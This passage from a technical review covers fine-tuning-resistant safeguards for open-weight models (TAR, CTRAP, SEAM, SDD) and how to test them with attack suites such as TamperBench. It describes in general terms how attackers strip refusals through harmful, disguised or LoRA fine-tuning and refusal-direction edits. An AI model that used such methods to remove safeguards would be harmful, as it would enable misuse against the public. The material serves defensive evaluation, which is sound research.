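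$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=-\log\sigma\left(\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tamper-resistance training, and γ sets how sensitive the loss is to a change in preference. If the attacked copy has the same odds of refusing rather than complying as the reference model, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as those odds rise and grows without limit as they fall.

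The simulated attacker fine-tunes on harmful answers from a public set of conversations. The developer then measures the loss on a separate part of the same set, modified to include refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues saved memory by computing the reference model's probabilities once, before training, instead of keeping a third set of weights loaded.

After 100 rounds of training with this loss, the attacked copy preferred the refusal in nearly every pair, at every point along the simulated attack. But the protection carried over poorly to real attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model in five ways on 541 harmful conversations from a different dataset, going through the data ten times. Prompts from HarmBench then succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct after the same attacks.

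New data and longer attacks probably explain part of this gap, but the preference loss also sets a weaker requirement than the entropy loss because it compares only two fixed answers. A copy can rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still be likely to produce another. Tamirisa and colleagues also note that the preference loss doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat. A nearly perfect preference score during training therefore doesn't reliably predict how often the attacked model will refuse.

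### The retain loss and its weight

The language-modelling part of TAR's retain loss measures only the model's predictions on the retain texts, and quite different internal states can produce the same predictions. The other part sets a stricter condition by keeping the activations close to those of the reference model, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that this helped preserve general ability.

Developers should screen the retain set for forbidden material before tuning the losses. TAR's retain set for biology combined biology texts from outside the restricted field with general instruction-following examples. After first releasing their models, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the instruction data contained a lot of material that belonged in the forget set. The retain loss had therefore been teaching the model some of what the other loss was meant to suppress, and certain prompts could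 draw it out without any fine-tuning. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings.

The developer also has to weight the two losses against each other. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the retain weight at 1 and tried two values of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ for biology:

| Weight on tamper resistance | General ability | Hazardous knowledge before attack | After attack, on average |
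|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=4$ | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The final model used a weight of 4, but a weight of 1 already gave most of the protection. Compared with no defence, a weight of 1 lowered general ability by 4.8 points and the attacker's result by 30.6. Raising the weight to 4 lowered general ability by another 7.8 points and the attacker's result by only another 4.7. For many purposes 1 would be the better choice, although two settings are too few to show where the best balance lies.

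The weight given to one loss can't be reused for another, because the losses have different scales. Tamirisa and colleagues used a weight of 3 with the entropy loss for chemistry and 0.1 with the preference loss for refusal.

### The case for self-destruction

When TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model also did poorly on ordinary subjects, whereas models with weaker defences usually kept their accuracy on them. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is then responsible for preserving general ability. Other researchers have made this loss of ability, or self-destruction, the goal.

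One argument for doing so is that a capable model can relearn almost anything. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples after two kinds of unlearning. Both methods slowed the attack at first, but by 400 steps the training and test losses had reached about the same level as in a model with no defence. The researchers attribute this to the model's general adaptability. Its broad knowledge and ability to learn survive the unlearning, and the attacker can use them. If they are right, removing selected knowledge does little good unless the attack also damages those general abilities.

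*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual goal, a model that explicitly refuses harmful requests, is more than safety requires. It proposes the weaker goal that the model should not produce harmful answers. A model that can no longer follow any instruction meets this goal.

A third argument is that an attacker can respond to anchoring, which slows progress, with a higher learning rate or more data. If progress on harmful data also damages the model, the same response does more damage. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe this as a dilemma in which an attack is either too weak to make the model harmful or so strong that it ruins the model.

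### CTRAP: collapse after one harmful step

In CTRAP, a copy that has taken one harmful step should answer everything with the same token $e$, in this case the word "error". Let $c_{i,t}$ be the text that comes before position $t$ of the reply in the $i$-th of $N$ ordinary conversations, and $T_i$ the length of that reply. The collapse loss is low when a model gives $e$ a high probability at every position:

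$$C(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta(e\mid c_{i,t})$$

With $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ for the loss on harmful answers, the developer minimises the ordinary alignment loss plus the collapse loss after the simulated step:

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,C\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on three models with seven to nine billion weights. On Gemma2-9B, after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, a classifier judged 11.3% of the model's exchanges harmful, compared with 65.5% without the defence and 58.0% with the best other defence they tried. When harmful examples made up a quarter of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the figure was 3.3%, compared with 28.4% without the defence. Fine-tuning on harmless data worked about as well with CTRAP as without it. Averaged over the three models,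 accuracy was the same on school mathematics and within a percentage point on two text-classification tasks.

The training took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training. It was also sensitive to its settings. In one test, the harmful share was 2.2% with the chosen step size α, but 12.2% with a step a tenth as large and 10.5% with one ten times as large.

These experiments give less direct evidence of collapse than of reduced harm. A sample answer from an attacked model consists almost entirely of the word "error". But Yi and colleagues also plot the collapse loss rising during harmful fine-tuning and take this as a sign that the trap has been triggered, although by their formula the loss should fall as the model collapses. A longer attack by Zloczower and colleagues suggests that harmful fine-tuning does not always trigger collapse. After three passes through 9,000 harmful examples,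 the StrongREJECT score of a CTRAP version of the chat model Zephyr-7B rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

### SEAM: opposing gradients

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, works on the gradients directly. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary data. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against $g_h$, the loss on ordinary data changes by approximately

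$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the attack improves the model's ordinary abilities too. When they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\,\frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

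$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the negated cross-entropy on harmful answers, which Wang and colleagues pass through a logarithm to keep it from destroying the model. The term is meant to make the attack take more steps, so that the damage has time to build up. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful prompts.

Minimising the cosine requires the derivative of a gradient, and so the Hessian that makes exact meta-learning expensive. Wang and colleagues avoid computing it by comparing gradients at two nearby points. For a direction $d$ and a small number ε,

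$$H d\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon d)-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The error shrinks with ε, but if ε is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. They set ε to 0.001. Even with this shortcut, training took about three times as long as without the cosine term.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at five learning rates, with 20 runs at each rate. A classifier scores harmfulness. General ability is the average score on four sets of multiple-choice questions, which was 51.6% for the original model.

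| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

This is close to the dilemma the researchers describe. Under weaker attacks the model keeps refusing but loses some ability, and under the strongest it outputs a string of disconnected small words. Without the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely unaffected, so that term causes the collapse. But its weight β has to be large enough. When Wang and colleagues cut it to a hundredth of the chosen value, one of the stronger attacks reached a harmfulness score of 67.5% and left ability at 47.3%.

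In this evaluation, an attack succeeds if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. No fine-tuning attack in the main set met both conditions on Llama-2-7B. Two attacks succeeded on newer models. One left an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model at 12.6% harmfulness and 35.5% ability, and the other left a three-billion-weight version at 17.5% and 40.4%. Both harmfulness scores are still far below the 77% or more that the same attacks reached on undefended models.

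SEAM offered almost no protection against an attack that edits the weights to remove the model's internal direction for refusal, without fine-tuning on harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 98% of prompts, compared with 99% on the original model. Such an edit doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it is unlikely to trigger the trap. Additional training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%.

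### SDD: irrelevant answers to harmful prompts

SDD needs only ordinary fine-tuning on unusual data. Chen and colleagues paired each of 8,000 harmful prompts with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with cyberbullying, for example, might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A program checked each pair and drew a new answer if the prompt and answer were too similar in meaning.

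The idea is that an attacker has to make harmful answers more likely than the model's current answers. Because these current answers are good, fluent text, making them less likely should damage the model's ability to write good text in general. But the damage might not spread that far, because a model could stop answering harmful prompts with biographies and still write biographies when asked. The theoretical support is also thin, since the proof covers a simplified linear model and shows only that general ability can fall under some conditions.

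The experiments are more persuasive. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80% of test prompts, and the SDD version gave none. On the base model, which had no earlier safety training, SDD lowered the rate from 43.3% to 18.1%. Harmful fine-tuning reduced the SDD chat model's MMLU score from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above guessing, while harmless fine-tuning raised it to 49.1%. The MMLU results don't include an undefended model after the same attack, so they don't show how much of the drop SDD caused.

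SDD also makes the released model behave oddly, since it answers harmful requests with unrelated text. Chen and colleagues tried adding a fixed refusal sentence before the unrelated text. This gave similar protection and made explicit refusals more common than in the original model, but the unrelated text still followed the refusal.

### Honest users with mixed data

Self-destruction could also harm users with no bad intentions. A company that wants to detect abusive messages needs abusive messages in its training data, and large collections of web text often contain some disallowed material that nobody has noticed. If such data triggered self-destruction, an honest user would end up with a damaged model. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users of TAR would have to keep forget-set text out of their data, which could make the method harder to use. When they tested harmless fine-tuning on economics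 texts, accuracy on economics questions rose by about five points, but that test didn't cover contaminated data.

Wang and colleagues reply most directly, with tests that fine-tuned SEAM models on ordinary instructions mixed with increasing amounts of harmful data. With 20% harmful data, general ability was almost unchanged at 50.8%, and the harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for an undefended model. They also trained on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. General ability rose slightly, and the share of safe prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. Yi and colleagues report that mixed data triggers CTRAP's trap more gradually, but for those mixtures their main experiments measured only harmful answers, not accuracy on the user's own task.

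An honest user of an open-weight model can also download the original again, so a collapse wastes a training run and the time needed to find the cause. Repairing the damaged copy isn't realistic. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, and its ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. A partial loss of ability may be worse for an honest user than a complete one, because it is easier to overlook.

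The SEAM results are reassuring for honest users whose datasets contain a modest amount of harmful text, at least at the one learning rate tested. At a 20% mixture, the model's general ability never fell, so its refusals protected it rather than collapse. This shows a limit of the whole strategy, because fine-tuning depends on the data and not on the user's intentions. An attacker can train on any mixture that is safe for an honest user without making the model collapse. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker add a loss on ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. These gains are small, but they leave for future work attacks designed to learn one specific harmful task while keeping the model capable.

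## A complete training run and its side effects

The biology version of TAR shows how these choices work together. Tamirisa and colleagues published the model, code and results, and other researchers then looked for side effects. The model resisted most of the attacks its developers tried, but training had damaged it in ways their main benchmark didn't detect.

### The data and the initial safeguard

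The developers began with biology texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They had a language model label each text as cell biology or not, which gave 7,558 texts for the forget set and 42,426 for the retain set. They expanded the forget set with 54,258 passages from a public set of AI-written biology material. They held out a third collection, of nearly 600,000 passages on hazardous biology, for testing. Most of what the model learned to suppress was therefore ordinary biology rather than instructions for making weapons.

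They used a private collection of hazardous texts for chemistry. For cybersecurity, they collected about 18,000 write-ups in which participants in hacking competitions explain how they solved the puzzles.

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Random Mapping, the initial safeguard. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on a text and $r(x)$ the fixed random vectors assigned to its tokens, the developer minimises

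$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{forget}}}\Big[1-\big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,r(x)\big)\big|\Big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

The first term falls to zero when the activations in every layer point in the same direction as the random vectors or the opposite direction. If training achieved this exactly, the direction of the activations at each position would depend only on the token there and would carry almost no information about the meaning of the passage. The second term is the usual loss for predicting ordinary text.

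### 750 rounds on eight processors

In each of the 750 rounds that followed, the simulated attack took 64 steps of 64 passages each, for a total of 4,096. When the attacker used the Pile texts, this was about two-thirds of the 6,046 available. Each round required 81 gradient computations, so the whole run required about 61,000. RMU, one of the unlearning methods in the same comparison, took 250 training steps.

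Memory was a bigger obstacle than the number of steps. Eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the loop needs nine sets of numbers of that size: the original weights, the attacked copy, the frozen reference model, the current gradient, the running total of tamper-resistance gradients, and two sets of averages for each of the two optimisers. Together they take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or 288 at four, excluding activations. The largest processors Tamirisa and colleagues used, NVIDIA A100s, hold 80 gigabytes each.

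They solved this by splitting the weights, gradients and optimiser averages across eight A100s, so that each processor stored only its own share. Each processor could add up its own share of the gradients and apply the total to the same share of the original weights, so the running total needed no extra communication. The project's code repository, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), recommends at least this much hardware for models of about eight billion weights. The code had not been tested on more than one machine, so a developer with a much larger model would have engineering work to do first.

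### Results against the developers' own attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology model in 26 ways but the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24, because they had no equally good held-out texts for those two subjects. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and they averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. They again measured general ability by accuracy on the other MMLU subjects.

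| Restricted field | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | General ability, undefended | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the chemistry and cybersecurity models had less knowledge to lose. A fairer comparison is the share of the original model's margin over guessing that the attacks recovered, which was about 22% for biology, 9% for chemistry and 17% for cybersecurity. All three shares are small, and the attacks would have recovered far more from an ordinary unlearned model.

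These are averages over similar attacks. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks trained on the Pile forget-set texts and differed only in settings such as the optimiser or the batch size. Two of the three pairs of simulated attackers had also used those texts. Two of the other attacks used the held-out hazardous texts. The average is therefore mainly evidence about changes of settings, and weaker evidence about changes of data. Attacks by other researchers later recovered most of the biology knowledge.

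TAR did much less to protect refusal. After fine-tuning, HarmBench prompts still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but both of its tables give 63.9%.) The defence also made the model easier to misuse before any attack, raising the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4%. The model's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3, even after another 100 steps of training on ordinary instructions, meant to restore some ability.

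Tamirisa and colleagues reply that resistance before fine-tuning wasn't their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. Representation rerouting would be a natural candidate, since it allowed only 1.4% of prompts to succeed before fine-tuning, though 84.8% succeeded afterwards. On its own, the refusal version of TAR makes the model 8.6 points more resistant to people who fine-tune it but 16.7 points less resistant to people who only send prompts, a trade few developers would accept.

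### What each stage contributes and costs

The biology models trained with one stage left out also show what each stage costs.

| Training | General ability | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Nearly all of the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. Random Mapping mainly lowers the score before an attack and improves the result afterwards by only 0.3 points.

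Random Mapping alone lowers general ability by 7.6 points, and the simulated attacks alone lower it by 4.8. Together they lower it by 12.6, close to the sum of the two. More than half of the drop therefore comes from Random Mapping, the initial safeguard, which adds almost nothing to resistance. A developer who wants a less damaging version of TAR could start by looking for a gentler initial safeguard. Giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight also limits the damage, but it reduces protection somewhat.

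### What the main benchmark missed

TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points across the three fields. Tamirisa and colleagues call this a modest trade-off and compare it to the accuracy image classifiers lose in adversarial training.

But MMLU is a poor test of whether a model can still write. Evaluators usually score it by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token, so the model never has to produce a sentence. In their paper on durability, Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on both the first released version of the biology model and a second version, which the developers had retrained after finding a fault in the data.

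| Test | Original model | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
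| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

All the scores except MT-Bench are percentages. The second release kept more than four-fifths of the original score on MMLU but about a fifteenth on GSM8K.

One answer to a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs began with her name and the right number of eggs, then broke down into pieces of words and computer code. Qi and colleagues found such nonsense on many questions in these tests, so the failures were more serious than small mistakes in arithmetic or layout. This explains how a model could score tolerably on MMLU and still be of little use.

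One possible reason is that errors build up over a long answer. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of being a stray one that ruins the rest of the answer. A multiple-choice question needs only one token, so it would go wrong 1% of the time, while a 100-token answer would avoid stray tokens only 37% of the time. TAR trains the attacked copy to spread its probability over the whole vocabulary on biology texts, and text drawn from such a distribution looks like these failures. If a little of this behaviour carries over to other subjects in the released weights, it will affect long answers most.

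Even these scores are best cases, because Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the better result for each test of ability. The formats differed only in whether the prompt began with a special token that marks the start of a text. With the token, the second release scored 0.0% on HumanEval and 0.2% on BBH. Without it, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 5.3 to 2.3, so no single format gives a user all the scores in the table. The original model's scores changed by at most 6.3 points between formats.

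The last two rows of the table show safety tests that measure compliance with harmful requests in general. The second release complied more often than the original model on both. The biology version of TAR has no loss that rewards refusing, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of its earlier safety training, as models do when fine-tuned on harmless data. A developer could try adding refusals to the retain set. At the least, developers need to test how a defence against one kind of misuse affects the others.

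### Harmless biology and harmless fine-tuning

Users who want to learn ordinary biology are the most likely to notice the defence. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none would help anyone make a weapon. The second release often answered them with strings of code and word fragments in several languages.

To measure this, they computed the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so fluent text has a low score. The original model's answers scored 3.8, the first release's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. In other prompt formats, the second release's answers scored between 45 and 92. Scores this high indicate that something is wrong, though a low score doesn't guarantee a good answer, since repetitive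 text is also easy to predict.

This result is less surprising given the forget set, whose largest parts were general biology texts. A question about microbiology or enzymes is closer to those texts than to most of the retain set. Training therefore removed more than the developers wanted, roughly as the data specified.

The evidence on harmless fine-tuning is better. Tamirisa and colleagues trained two of their models for two passes over economics texts, then tested them on school-level economics and the restricted field.

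| Model | Economics before | Economics after | WMDP before | WMDP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology version | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemistry version | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models learned some economics, and neither recovered much hazardous knowledge. So a model can still be adapted after TAR, which was one of the conditions for a good defence.

This was a mild test, however, because the learning rate was a tenth of the lower rate the simulated attackers used, and economics is very different from biology. The scores again come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure whether the tuned model could write a coherent page about inflation. The test also lacked an undefended model as a baseline for how much economics the same training would normally teach. The result is therefore of little use to a company that wants to build a tutor for medical students.

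### The contaminated retain set

Tamirisa and colleagues released the first biology model on 7 August 2024 and the second on 14 October. The first model's instruction data contained forget-set material, so the retain loss preserved some of the knowledge that TAR was meant to suppress.

The standard test did not detect this. It presents each WMDP question as plain text ending in "Answer:" and takes as the answer whichever letter from A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The first release scored 24.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format, which adds markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model now tended to reply in sentences that didn't start with an answer letter. When GPT-4o or a person read the replies and identified the chosen option, accuracy was above 45%.

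The fault probably showed up in the chat format because the contaminated data consisted of instructions and answers. The retain loss would have preserved the knowledge mainly where the model was answering a user, and the plain format doesn't resemble that setting. But a much smaller change also brought back some of the knowledge, as the next table shows. For that table, Qi and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four letters.

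| Prompt format | Original model | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain, with start token | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat, with start token | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one token to the plain question raised the first release's score by almost 16 points. The original model's score drops by up to 23 points in the chat format, although its knowledge of biology is unchanged, because comparing letters works badly when a model tends to answer in sentences. A low score in one format can therefore mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the test failed to detect it.

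The second release, trained on cleaned data, stayed near 25% in the chat format, including when Qi and colleagues had people read its full replies. It was also better at reasoning and programming than the first release and complied with fewer harmful requests, but it was still far worse than the original model on all three.

The model got worse at harmless biology. Cleaning the data removed material that leaked hazardous knowledge, but that material had apparently also maintained the model's ability to answer ordinary biology questions. A developer might put carefully chosen biology answers back into the retain set, but would have to separate harmless from hazardous material more precisely than the first attempt did.

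The developers found a second fault at about the same time. A software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. The original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After the correction, results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the data, and the main tests now stop at 500. The biology model's average score after attack also rose from 31.3% to 35.2% in the revised paper, though the set of attacks changed as well.

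### Checks to run before any attack

Testing against attacks takes a lot of computation. Running 26 attacks three times each, at 500 steps per run, takes 39,000 steps, close to the 48,000 that TAR simulated in training. The results are also hard to interpret if the model was already broken, because a model that produces nonsense will score about 25% on WMDP whether or not the defence works. A developer can find most of the problems described here sooner and with much less computation.

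The first check, before training, is to search the retain set for forbidden material, especially in general instruction data from elsewhere, which can cover any subject. Tamirisa and colleagues had already used a language model to sort the Pile texts, and a developer could filter the instructions in a similar way. It's also worth printing the order of the data in two runs with different seeds to confirm that it changes.

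Once the model is trained, the developer should ask it the hazardous questions in several formats, with and without the chat markers and the start token, and have someone read a sample of the full replies. The developer should also test the original model in each format, since its scores show how much that format understates what a model knows. If the trained model scores well above chance in any format, the safeguard has failed without an attack, and testing its resistance to fine-tuning is pointless until that is fixed.

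The developer should test the model's abilities with tasks that require it to write. Tests of school mathematics, short programs or conversation would each have exposed TAR's problems immediately, as would reading twenty of the model's answers. Some of the questions should be harmless ones from just outside the restricted field, where an overly broad forget set does the most damage. The developer should also repeat the refusal tests for kinds of harm that the defence doesn't cover.

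Developers should test harmless fine-tuning on several subjects, including at least one close to the restricted field, at the learning rates customers would use, to see whether honest users can adapt the model. The same run can also show whether the unlearning was real. Qi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on unrelated data for this purpose, because if hazardous knowledge comes back after training on texts that don't contain it, the unlearning had only suppressed it.

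It helps to save the model after each stage and run the checks on every saved version. With TAR, these checks would have shown that Random Mapping had already lowered general ability by 7.6 points before the first simulated attack.

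## How to measure resistance to fine-tuning

After these checks, the developer can attack the model to find out whether any attack within the stated budget makes it both harmful and useful. Failed attacks support the claim of protection only if the developer searched thoroughly for attacks.

### Preparing the attacks

The developer first writes down the threat model, including what the test leaves out. Most defences in this field assume the attacker will fine-tune the model, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that simpler methods can get harmful answers from defended models without fine-tuning.

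The next step is to assemble several classes of attack, which differ first in their training data. Harmful data contains the material the safeguard should block. Harmless data tests whether the safeguard survives ordinary use. Disguised data adds something to harmful examples, such as a fixed trigger phrase, a change of style or an innocent-sounding justification. Tests of open weights should include disguised data too, since a disguised attack was the most effective on 14 of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

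Attacks also differ in how they change the weights. The test needs to include both full fine-tuning and adapters such as LoRA, because a defence trained against one may not resist the other.

The best settings for an attack, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, differ from model to model, so the developer should search for them separately for each model and attack. Reusing the settings that worked on the original model would favour the defence, because the defence may have changed how the model responds to those settings. Some settings matter more than others. When Hossain and colleagues varied a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding two more optimisers to the search didn't make the attack stronger, but increasing the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to 0.7.

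Qi and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. This requires some idea of how the defence works, which a plot of the attacker's loss can help to show. If the loss jumps in the first few steps, for example, the defence may work by making training unstable, and a more stable form of training may get round it. Qi and colleagues recommend checking that the result doesn't depend on one piece of software. When they repeated attacks on two defences with a widely used training library instead of the defenders' own code, the attacks were generally more successful and more consistent.

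### Repeats, baselines and averages

The developer should run each attack several times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data. Qi and colleagues used five seeds. The original tests of one defence, representation noising, used code that never shuffled the data, so repeating them would have given the same result.

A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows why occasional successes matter. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

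$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. An attack that works one time in five succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. The probability rises to 89% with ten attempts and 99% with twenty.

Five runs can expose a fragile defence, but by the same formula they are too few to show that a defence is reliable. An attack with a 45% chance of success would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 failures in a row.

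The developer should also attack an undefended copy of the same model, using the same budget and a separate search for the best attack settings. If an attack fails on the undefended copy, its failure on the defended one is no evidence of resistance. The comparison also shows how much of any lost ability comes from the defence and how much from the attack alone. The MMLU tests of SDD lacked this baseline, so they could not separate the two effects.

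Evaluators need to measure both harm and ability throughout the attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compares a model that stays safe for 400 steps with one that fails at step 50. If both end up equally harmful, a test at the end would miss this difference. The paper also reports that safety and ability sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, so a single measurement can be misleading. Since an attacker can keep the weights from any step, the worst case may occur before the last step.

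Finally, the developer should report the worst result as well as the mean. The first version of the TAR paper averaged 28 attacks, and Qi and colleagues point out that only two of them used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 25% on WMDP and two restore it to 70%. The mean is 28%, which suggests near-complete protection, but an attacker would choose one of the two that worked. Averaging within each class of attack first, and then across classes, would at least prevent twenty variants of one attack from outweighing all the other attacks.

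### TamperBench

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, automates much of this procedure. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data: one uses full fine-tuning, one uses LoRA, one trains on French translations, and three use disguises. Two more fine-tune on harmless text from books, one with LoRA and one without. The ninth perturbs the numerical encoding of the prompt and doesn't change the weights.

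For each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a program runs 40 trials, using earlier results to choose the settings for later trials. Each trial fine-tunes a copy of the model, then measures harm with StrongREJECT and ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers discard every trial that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its starting value (to below about 53% for a model that starts at 59%) and report the most harmful model that remains. Testing 21 models this way takes 6,720 training runs.

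Hossain and colleagues summarise each model by its highest harm score from any attack and its average score over the malicious attacks. They suggest the average indicates how much searching an attacker might have to do.

TamperBench favours defences that withstand a thorough search for attack settings. It also suits self-destruction defences, because an attack that ruins the model doesn't count as a success. But the 10% limit is relative to the defended model's score, so a defence that has already damaged the model makes the limit easier to meet. The released TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, so an attacked copy could pass with just over 16%, which is too low to be of much use. The permitted drop of 1.8 points is also barely larger than the standard error of a score from 560 questions, which is about 1.6 points here.

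The search may also underestimate some attacks, because it optimizes only for high harm scores and the researchers apply the limit on lost ability afterwards. If most of the 40 trials damage the model too much, few are left to choose from, and a search that also aimed to preserve ability might find a stronger attack. The researchers didn't run a search for the attack on the prompt's encoding, because each run takes seven to eight times as much computation as fine-tuning, so its lower scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

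Anyone citing a TamperBench result should specify the version of the paper. Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defence in an earlier abstract, but they conclude in the current paper that existing defences largely fail.

### Cost curves

TamperBench varies many settings and measures the model at the end of each run. Zloczower and colleagues instead fix nearly everything about the attack and follow it for a long time. They plot the model's harmfulness and ability against the number of harmful-answer tokens the attacker has trained on, counting repeats.

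Each attack fine-tunes the model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs (3,375 steps), at one of three learning rates. The model is saved at 21 points, which are closer together early in training. At each checkpoint, a StrongREJECT judge scores the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts that weren't in the training data, and 600 multiple-choice questions measure its ability. An undefended copy goes through the same attack, and both curves appear on the same plot. The 96 attacks required about two million answers to harmful prompts in total.

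The method adapts a check from research on adversarial images, where evaluators plot an attack's success rate against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. If the curve is still rising at the right-hand edge, the test stopped too early to establish a limit. A successful defence keeps the harm curve well below the undefended model's across the whole plot, without reducing the model's ability before the attack. The plot also shows when an attack ruins the model, which can't be seen from a harm curve alone.

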